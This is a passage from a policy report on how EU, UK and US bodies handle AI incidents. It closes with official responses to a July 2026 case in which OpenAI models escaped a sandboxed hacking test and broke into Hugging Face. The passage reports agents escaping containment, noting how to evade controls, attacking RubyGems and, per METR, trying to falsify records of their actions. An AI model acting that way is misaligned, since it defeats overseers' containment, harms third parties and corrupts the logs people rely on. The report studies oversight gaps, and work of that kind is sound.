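| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate limit |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |
| Later reports | Every 4 weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution | A complete report if the first was incomplete |
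| What the authority must do | No fixed step | Take appropriate measures within 7 days and notify the Commission |

The five-day limit matters most for incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. Article 3(49) does not mention cyberattacks, so a company that has not signed the Code could argue that a hack without serious damage was not a serious incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the break-in was reportable, and OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office.

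Reports under the Code also contain much more than California's "short and plain statement". The first one must describe the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence and the company's response, and include any recommendations the company has for the AI Office. The final report adds a root cause analysis and any related patterns the company has noticed, including near misses. The Commission has assured companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts that this will necessarily hold in practice.

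When national authorities receive a report under Article 73, they must notify the Commission immediately, even if they have taken no other action, and take appropriate measures within seven days. The provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

The AI Office has no comparable duties when it receives a report about a model. Under the articles on its investigations, it "may" ask questions, "may" evaluate the model and "may" request changes. The AI Act therefore leaves in place the kind of discretion that Billings and Jorling took out of the Clean Air Act, and does so for the incidents most likely to involve frontier developers.

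### What the Digital Omnibus did to Article 73

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital rules. The part on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026. The high-risk requirements for sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, were due to start six days later. The regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027, and moved the requirements for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

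The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set out what their providers must do. It did not formally postpone the duty to report incidents, which is in Article 73 of Chapter IX and has applied since 2 August 2026. But because the rules that make a system "high-risk" are postponed, a provider could plausibly argue that it does not yet have a high-risk system to report on.

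Article 111 supports that argument because it exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules begin, unless their providers later change the design significantly. The Commission does not appear to have publicly settled the question. National authorities will probably receive few compulsory reports before December 2027, and they may never receive any about some older systems.

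Companies may also have to wait for guidance. The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. A draft appeared that September in the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), with comments due by 7 November. At the end of May 2026 only the draft was available, and the Commission does not seem to have published a final version since. Even the guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were open for consultation until 23 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026).

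Under the draft, according to the law firm Freshfields, companies would judge environmental harm partly by how long it lasts, how far it spreads and whether anyone can reverse it. If nobody knows where an incident happened, the company would report it where the system's user does business. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, warns that failure to report can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

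Under the Omnibus, a company that develops both a model and a high-risk system built on it will usually report incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office will then have to act within seven days, as national authorities do under Article 73. This could matter a great deal for companies such as OpenAI and Google, which build products on their own models, but mostly after 2027.

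### From a question to a fine

The AI Office would normally begin with a request for information under Article 91, though it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. It can demand the documents that the Act requires companies to keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they are complying. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline for an answer and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

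The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, mainly those that had not already been talking to the AI Office informally. Further requests concerned OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

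Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. It must first consult the AI Board, on which each member state has a representative. The Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses access risks a fine.

The AI Office has less experience with evaluations than with requests for information. Before August it had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The European Commission's *Call for participants* shows that in late November the AI Office was still looking for expert advice on "embedded evaluations",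 presumably tests by evaluators who work inside a company.

Article 93 then lets the Commission request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern"
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model

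Article 93(1)(a) of the AI Act lets the Commission require companies to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but it doesn't cover Article 55, which contains the duty to report serious incidents. If a company fails to report one, the Commission could still request the missing information under Article 91 or fine the company for breaking Article 55. Under Article 93(1)(b), the Commission can order a company to make a model safer only after an evaluation has raised serious concerns about systemic risk, so any delay in organising evaluations also delays these orders.

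Recalling a model is the most drastic measure. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly said a recall was possible "in extreme cases". Cornelißen describes this as new in connection with actual incidents. Many European businesses rely on American models, so a recall would disrupt them as well as the developer. The Clean Air Act's threat to close factories lost some of its credibility for a similar reason. A restriction on one version or feature seems more likely.

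A fine under Article 101 can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent for companies that withhold information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for every offence. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Before imposing a fine under Article 101, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond.

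### Qualified alerts from the scientific panel

The AI Office can also learn of dangers from a scientific panel of independent experts, which the Act created. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. Once the AI Office has informed the AI Board, the Commission may use any of the powers above.

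The scientific panel's alerts are a form of McCubbins and Schwartz's fire alarm. They avoid one of the flaws Bawn identified, since the panel's experts have reputations to protect and have to explain themselves. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company, which outside campaigners cannot do. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to act on an alert or publish a reply. The panel is also new. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that its members first met in person on 23 November 2026.

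Others can also raise concerns. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a right to complain to the AI Office, and national authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched tools for complaints and whistleblowing. Whistleblowers could be especially useful because Article 55 relies on companies to report their own incidents. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, in May 2026, but outside researchers did not publish their account until September.

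### How long a case can stay open

The Code's reporting schedule keeps the AI Office informed about an incident for months. If a company took six months to resolve a cybersecurity breach, it would send a first report within five days, about six updates at four-week intervals and a final report up to two months after the resolution. The AI Office would receive reports for about eight months, and the company would have to keep its records for at least five years.

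A formal investigation could last much longer. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023. The Commission opened a case against the social network X that December, announced preliminary findings the following July and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, in December 2025. Officials, company lawyers and journalists had to return to the case at each step. A company can also challenge an AI Act fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

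AI Act cases have several similar stages. Officials can hold a structured dialogue before each request for information, access to a model or measures. They must also tell the AI Board about any measure they take after a qualified alert. The Board brings together all 27 EU governments and meets every few months. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that its tenth meeting was on 18 November 2026 and the next was due in early March. Uuk also reports that the AI Office briefed another advisory body on enforcement and incidents in November. EU officials can therefore still discuss an incident long after newspapers have stopped covering it.

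The AI Office can also leave an open file untouched, because Articles 91 to 93 set deadlines for companies but none for the Office. The main exception is a new rule from the Omnibus. If a national authority has good reason to suspect that a company has broken the Act with a system under the AI Office's supervision, it can ask the Office to look into the case. The Office must reply within four months that it will use its powers, or explain why it won't. The rule covers only AI systems, such as chatbots, and does not apply directly to the models they run on.

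American environmental groups used citizen suits to make the EPA carry out its duties. Campaigners would find it hard to do the same to the AI Office, because the AI Act gives it few duties after an incident and EU courts restrict who can sue the Commission for inaction. Whether a case continues therefore depends more on whether officials want to pursue it.

The Commission can also close a case early. If a company commits to reducing a systemic risk, the Commission may make the commitment legally binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". Christoph thinks that such commitments could get results without years of litigation. They could also take an incident off the agenda before outsiders know whether the company's changes worked. For AI systems, the Omnibus lets the AI Office reopen a case if a company breaks its commitment or gave misleading information. Article 93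 has no such clause for models, although the Commission could still fine a company that failed to comply.

The Act requires several reviews. By 2 August 2028 the Commission must report to the European Parliament and the member states on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. A public review of the whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it, is due a year later and every four years after that. The yearly reviews cover only the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. As in California, nobody has to reconsider the definition of an incident every year. Legislators don't have to vote on the reviews, which makes them a weaker prompt to act than an expiring law.

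### What stays secret

Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code, national security and their own investigations. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and they must delete it once they no longer need it. The article does not stop them from issuing warnings, but it gives them several reasons to disclose little about an incident.

The Commission has already been cautious about disclosing details of an incident. In September it confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders could not judge whether OpenAI had met its deadline. The Commission also declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

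The AI Act doesn't require even an anonymous yearly summary of incidents like the one Cal OES must produce. The AI Office must publish its decisions on AI systems, including the company's name and any penalty, but the articles on models contain no similar requirement. The Commission often announces large fines anyway, but the public might never learn of a case that ended after a few letters.

### A small office with a growing workload

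The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 employees in July 2026, according to The Next Web. They have to deal with several of the world's richest companies and with risks as different as biological weapons and mass manipulation. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned that the AI Office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030.

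The Omnibus made the shortage worse by giving the AI Office responsibility for many AI systems, including those built into very large online platforms, in addition to models. It also lets the AI Office recover the cost of its work on AI systems from companies that break the rules. That money could help eventually, but it would come only after a successful investigation. Mätzler reports a more immediate improvement, the appointment of a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

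National authorities are another weak point. Member states had to name theirs by 2 August 2025, but many missed the deadline, and it is hard to tell how many have done so since. A company can't easily report an incident under Article 73 in a country that has not decided who should receive the report. The postponement of the high-risk rules gives governments more time to name their authorities but also makes the task less urgent.

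### Pressure to simplify the Act

The Omnibus weakened the AI Act before its high-risk rules had ever applied, and this single law postponed a set of deadlines by 12 to 16 months. Congress also delayed the Clean Air Act's limits on cars, but it did so repeatedly, and carmakers had to make their case in public hearings several times.

The delay did not apply to general-purpose models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not affect the powers that took effect on 2 August. Most of the supervised companies are American or Chinese, which may make it easier for European politicians to support enforcement than if the rules mainly affected local employers. But this also makes enforcement a foreign policy issue, and the Commission has been trying to persuade the United States to agree to global rules.

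The AI Office has some organised supporters. According to Uuk, in November campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to check companies' claims, because its most demanding rules depend heavily on what companies declare about themselves. These supporters are a much smaller group than the interests that built up around Medicare or homeland security grants, but they can at least ask the AI Office what happened to an open case.

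### Models that are not yet on the market

The most serious legal doubt is whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market. Lawyers quoted in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) argue that this exemption puts testing outside the Act. Their reading is supported by one of the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, which states that the duties for general-purpose models apply once those models are on the market.

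The Commission can reasonably argue that the exemption does not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Arnold and Llerena note that OpenAI's agents used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. The exemption covers work before release, and customers were already using GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI ran the test. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has also maintained that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents.

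It would be harder for the AI Office to act on an escape that involved only an unreleased model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat later versions built on the same main training run as part of one model's life cycle, before and after release. Under this reading, the Act could cover an unreleased upgrade of a model already on sale, but not an entirely new model. According to act legal, the Code's incident commitments also apply throughout a model's life cycle, but the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the law.

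Article 2(8) has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, with the aim of gathering reliable data. An accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well, even though a model that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world.

SB 53 is clearer than Europe's law about unreleased models, because it applies as soon as a company begins to train one above the threshold. Europe's law covers more kinds of harm but possibly fewer models. Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents like the Hugging Face break-in may not be reportable. The Court of Justice could settle the matter, but it may not be able to until a company challenges a Commission decision.

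## What can AI safety institutes do without legal powers?

AI safety institutes have none of the EU AI Office's legal powers. They test models with the developers' consent, and their governments can stop them from publishing the results. Their main asset is staff who can judge for themselves how dangerous a new model is, which few other officials can do.

The British and American governments announced their institutes in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the Trump administration renamed the American one CAISI that June. In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes an executive order that told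 federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which is probably the reason for the new name. Most of the centre's troubles in 2026 happened while it was still called CAISI.

### Two institutes without a statute

No Act of Parliament or Congress establishes either institute. The British one is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency inside the Commerce Department. British ministers and US officials could merge, shrink or close their institutes without a vote.

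| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a ministry, with no statute of its own | Part of NIST, with no statute of its own |
| Money per year | About £66 million | $10 million from Congress, plus about $5 million from a loan |
| Staff | More than three times as many as CAISI | No permanent director since July 2026 |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
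| Publication | Research papers, test results and a trends report | Guidance on testing, but no model assessments since June 2026 |
| Access to leaders | Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI | Officials report informally to the White House |

The £66 million is the UK institute's own figure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (summer 2026) puts British funding at almost six times CAISI's. A later Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), puts it at about eight times, mainly because it leaves out the loan. By either estimate, the United States has most of the leading AI companies but spends far less than Britain on testing their models.

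The UK institute also seems to get more out of its access than CAISI does. Developers usually publish a "system card" with a new model, describing what it can do and how they tested it. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had discovered, and none from CAISI. This is a rough comparison, since companies choose what goes into the cards and CAISI may have reported some findings privately. But it shows how much an institute can do with only a developer's consent. The UK institute was finding faults in Mythos while the EU AI Office was still struggling to get access to it.

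The British institute is closer to the rest of its government. It shares its findings with regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

### CAISI's year

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards that company. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about CAISI's agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

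The year's biggest federal decision about particular AI models also came in June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The controls in effect forced the company to withdraw both models, and the department lifted them before the end of the month. CAISI seems to have tested Mythos or Fable a few days before they went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the technology could do. According to Transformer, however, the outcome depended on a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and the treasury secretary Scott Bessent. Fall was not among the seven officials Politico named as taking part in the first discussions. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday.

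Transformer's reporting relies partly on unnamed sources, and outsiders cannot know what CAISI's tests found or who read the results. Even so, CAISI exists to tell the government how dangerous a model is, and it should have been included when the government decided whether to block one.

Chris Fall resigned as CAISI director on 20 July, three months into the job and in the same month as the Hugging Face break-in. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and officials expected to name a successor within weeks but still had not done so in November. Also in July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) cites CNBC's observation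 that the Commerce Department was on the list of participating federal bodies but CAISI was not.

The chain of command changed next. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan to have three senior CAISI officials report to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A Commerce official replied that six months earlier the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally.

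Critics of this arrangement fear the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Its defenders think CAISI will gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could be right. CAISI lacked influence over the Mythos decision, and its staff may have more if they work for Kratsios and Cairncross. But an assessment that only the White House reads cannot bring an incident to the attention of Congress or the press.

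CAISI can still explain in public how to test a model, but not what it found when it tested one. On 24 November it asked for public comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability that people gain from using AI, for example in making a weapon. Members of Congress began asking in August why the assessments had stopped, but they could not point to a breach of the law, because no law had required CAISI to publish them. A campaign group also could not sue over the missing reports the way environmental groups had sued EPA over lead.

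### The bills in Congress

Three proposals would write CAISI into law, and all have supporters in both parties. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, reintroduced one of them, the Future of AI Innovation Act, in February 2026. The announcement, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026), emphasises voluntary standards and American leadership and does not mention a budget. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which includes $100 million a year for CAISI, would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department.

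The third has made the most progress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), sponsored by Jay Obernolte, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only limits spending, and Congress has to vote the money separately each year. Congress provided up to $10 million for 2026.

Almost everyone involved agreed that $20 million was too little. According to summaries in FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Obernolte has said that the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year, and Kratsios told a House committee that it would benefit from more resources. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in the last week of June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Obernolte proposed raising the sum to $100 million and then withdrew the amendment. House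 rules barred the committee from exceeding the $20 million ceiling that the Appropriations Committee had set.

Some of the bill's clauses address problems CAISI had in 2026. The Commerce Department would have three months to appoint a director. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency discussion of AI policy, a rule that would have given Fall a right to join the talks on Mythos. The director could also send assessments straight to the National Security Council.

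The bill would do much less to keep an incident in public view. The director "may" publish an evaluation but would not have to, so an administration could halt the reports again without breaking the law. Information from a company could become public only with the company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. It is unclear whether a fault that CAISI found in its own tests would count as information from the company. The Commerce Department would have to report to two congressional committees every year on CAISI's budget, goals, staffing gaps and new AI capabilities that affect national security, but it would not have to cover incidents. On the same day, the committee approved a separate bill for a voluntary NIST programme to track flaws in AI systems, which could fill part of that gap.

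The Act would also expire five years after it became law. This would put pressure on CAISI's supporters, whereas the Patriot Act's expiry dates put pressure on officials who wanted to keep that law's powers. If Congress did nothing, CAISI would lose its legal basis, so a company that disliked it would only have to wait. The expiry date would still guarantee one debate about AI testing in the early 2030s, whatever the public was thinking about by then.

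None of the three proposals seems to have advanced further by early December 2026, and any that have not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire with this Congress. Democrats take over the majority that month. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reported that Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was already lobbying the new members. A bill that passed its committee unanimously has a decent chance of returning, but a member will have to reintroduce it.

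### What the UK institute publishes

The UK institute publishes research papers, free software for running tests, and results for some individual models. In December 2025 it also published a *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests of more than 30 models. Its figures were easy for a busy official to grasp. For example, models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The institute's testers needed ten minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours to find one for a model released six months later.

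Figures like these could give legislators a number to ask about, as the yearly error rates for improper payments did. They can only do so if new editions keep coming out, and no law requires them.

New models bring the institute back to the subject more reliably than incidents do. Several times a year, its testers examine a model that a company is about to release, and some of their findings appear in the system card. But the card describes the new model, and nobody has to use it to explain what became of the fault behind an earlier escape.

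None of the institute's regular publications is meant to follow up a particular incident. British law has no equivalent of SB 53 or Article 55 of the EU AI Act, so companies do not have to tell the institute when something goes wrong. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned about this gap in 2024 and called for a national reporting system. For now, the institute's managers decide whether to look into a case such as the Hugging Face break-in, and they depend on the company for most of the evidence.

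Ministers have promised a law that could give Britain's AI safety institute legal powers. Labour's 2024 manifesto committed the party to binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that the legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The government then repeatedly postponed its bill, and in the summer of 2026 Transformer still described the institute as having no direct regulatory powers. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has a private bill that would create an AI Authority to coordinate regulators, but it would not establish the institute in law, and such bills rarely pass without the government's help.

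### The international network of institutes

The institutes also work together through an international network. Nine countries, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched it with the European Union in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have run joint tests to check whether they get the same results from the same model. The third round, in July 2025, covered AI agents in several languages. That December the members met in San Diego, made Britain the coordinator and removed the word "safety" from the network's name. They have no treaty or fixed calendar, and their meetings have often coincided with larger AI summits. The joint tests help them agree on methods, which would be useful if two governments had to examine the same dangerous model. But the network has no procedure for investigating an incident, and it can hardly keep pursuing one that a member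 government wants to drop.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* has the most dependable schedule of any publication in this field. The governments that met at Bletchley Park commissioned it. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads its roughly 100 expert authors, and its secretariat is at the UK institute. An interim version appeared in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, each shortly before a summit of world leaders. The team also published two short updates in autumn 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. The report summarises the evidence on what AI can do and what could go wrong, but it does not recommend policies, so governments have nothing to accept or refuse. The Council on Environmental Quality's annual reports share this weakness. The United States did not endorse the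 second edition.

### Databases of incidents

Two public projects try to record AI incidents without needing anyone's permission. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Its software scans news stories from around the world, picks out those about harm or potential harm from AI, and groups them by event. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, relies more on people. Anyone can submit a news story or other public account, and editors decide whether it belongs to an existing incident or describes a new one, which gets its own number. Later stories about the incident, such as news of a lawsuit, go under the same number.

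A permanent entry helps a journalist or a legislator's assistant check whether something similar has happened before. No company can delay it or remove details. But since both collections depend mainly on published accounts, their editors learn about an incident only after somebody else has revealed it. For example, they had little to enter for four months after the RubyGems attack.

Reliance on the news also makes the totals hard to interpret. A rise in the OECD's monthly count could mean that AI is causing more harm or that more reporters are writing about it. If editors lose interest, the count may fall while the harm continues. A record built from press coverage is therefore weakest in the later stages of Downs's cycle, when a standing body most needs a source of its own. In 2025 the OECD published a common framework of 29 criteria for describing incidents. If governments adopted it for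 their mandatory reports and agreed to share those reports, the monitor would have a source besides the news.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company can see incidents that never reach the news. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six people from METR much the same access as its own employees. It compared them to the government examiners who work full-time inside large American banks. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI.

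Both companies kept some control over what the public learns. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. The four organisations at OpenAI also publish independently, although the company can remove confidential information and ask them to delay a report. They can refuse a delay, but an evaluator that hopes for a second phase has a reason to agree, and a few weeks could be enough for a report to miss a hearing or a vote.

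Anthropic's comparison with banking leaves out bank examiners' legal powers. A bank cannot send its examiners home, because statutes give them the right to be on site and inspect its books. METR's staff are inside Anthropic because the company invited them. Their findings may reach the public sooner, though, since bank examiners' findings are normally confidential. If METR published regularly and followed up on problems it had already described, it could do some of what an air crash investigator does. Neither agreement requires anyone in government to read the results.

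### Expertise without the power to compel

The National Transportation Safety Board cannot force a regulator or an airline to follow its recommendations, yet its reports keep crashes on the agenda for years. The former 9/11 commissioners had even less power when they graded the government in 2005. Both cases suggest that a respected body can hold attention just by publishing what it knows. Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate with good testers, because they find dangerous faults before criminals do. The Associated Press noted that by August 2026 OpenAI was urging policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

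But the crash investigators have a legal right to the wreckage and a legal duty to report on it, and the commissioners no longer worked for the government they were assessing. CAISI had none of these protections. Its technical staff, who include Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, were widely thought to be among the best in Washington. The administration ended their public influence without having to dismiss them. It stopped CAISI's reports, while the testing continued.

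A frightening event did not strengthen the centre either. Shortly before Fall resigned, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that Congress might show little interest until "some scary thing happens", and that there could then be a rush to strengthen CAISI. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that same month. In November the centre still had a budget of $10 million a year and an acting director.

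The UK institute is the better evidence for the optimistic view, since it has kept its funding, its access and its freedom to publish, though it has had friendly ministers throughout. Most of the companies it tests are American, so British politicians would have little leverage if OpenAI or Anthropic decided to stop cooperating. The institute could only make the refusal public, if ministers let it, whereas the EU AI Office could fine the company.

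## What did these bodies do after the Hugging Face breach of July 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out and spent days breaking into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained some private data. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it publishes.

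### What the companies disclosed in July

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. It had already reported the incident to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said publicly that its models had carried out the break-in.

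One day before that statement, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a test and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that no law requires AI companies to tell the public about such events, the way California requires companies to disclose data breaches. OpenAI's disclosure was therefore voluntary, but silence would have been risky because Hugging Face had already told the public and law enforcement.

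The federal government said very little. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reported on 23 July that the White House was monitoring the incident. The FBI declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). Neither the White House nor the FBI appears to have published findings since.

Executives at other AI companies pressed OpenAI for more information. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July, and that on 24 July the company promised a technical report but didn't say when it would appear. On 28 July Hugging Face published a 23-page account, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own statement, by Fortune's (2026) count. In one of them, OpenAI disclosed that the models had also used exposed passwords or keys to get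 into four accounts on four other services. On 29 July OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, would examine the models' behaviour.

### Attorneys general and the California Assembly

State attorneys general were the first officials to demand evidence. On 3 August, Brenna Bird of Iowa announced a coalition of 15 states (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The coalition told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the break-in, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). With no better source available from any incident-reporting system, the coalition's letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) cites news stories for its facts, including a Reuters report of 24 July that OpenAI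 had failed to notice the hacking for a week.

One of the 15, the Alabama Attorney General (2026), went further on 24 August by announcing a subpoena to OpenAI. Alabama has not announced a result.

The California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on 10 August. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES testified that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

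Snow's answer is debatable, because SB 53 covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. KQED thought the law excluded safety tests like OpenAI's, but Arnold and Llerena had concluded that the exclusion was unlikely to apply. They were less sure about deception, because when they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

METR's findings on 26 August strengthened the case for deception. Its researchers found that agents had worked on ways to falsify the records of their actions, and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated. A lawyer could reply that trying to fool an automatic marking system is not quite the same as deceiving OpenAI. The law's other main condition, a higher risk of catastrophe, also remained in dispute. Cal OES does not seem to have reconsidered. In September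 its spokesperson told Mission Local that the Act was never meant to cover every cyberattack connected with an AI company.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, became more critical over the same weeks. In July he told KQED that the law was strong but unfinished. In September he told Mission Local that the incident would have been reportable under SB 1047, his earlier bill, and that the critics who had called the risks it addressed science fiction were wrong. Wiener was running for Congress, which gave him another reason to keep talking about the subject.

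### California's attorney general

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had opened an investigation by early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, quotes him as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

In 2025 Bonta was one of the officials who approved OpenAI's change of corporate structure in return for a binding agreement on security. The agreement's terms included a safety review of each model by an internal committee. His office therefore had dealings with OpenAI, and promises to check, that did not depend on SB 53 or on a report to Cal OES. The state's lawsuit, filed on 15 November, is still open.

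### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

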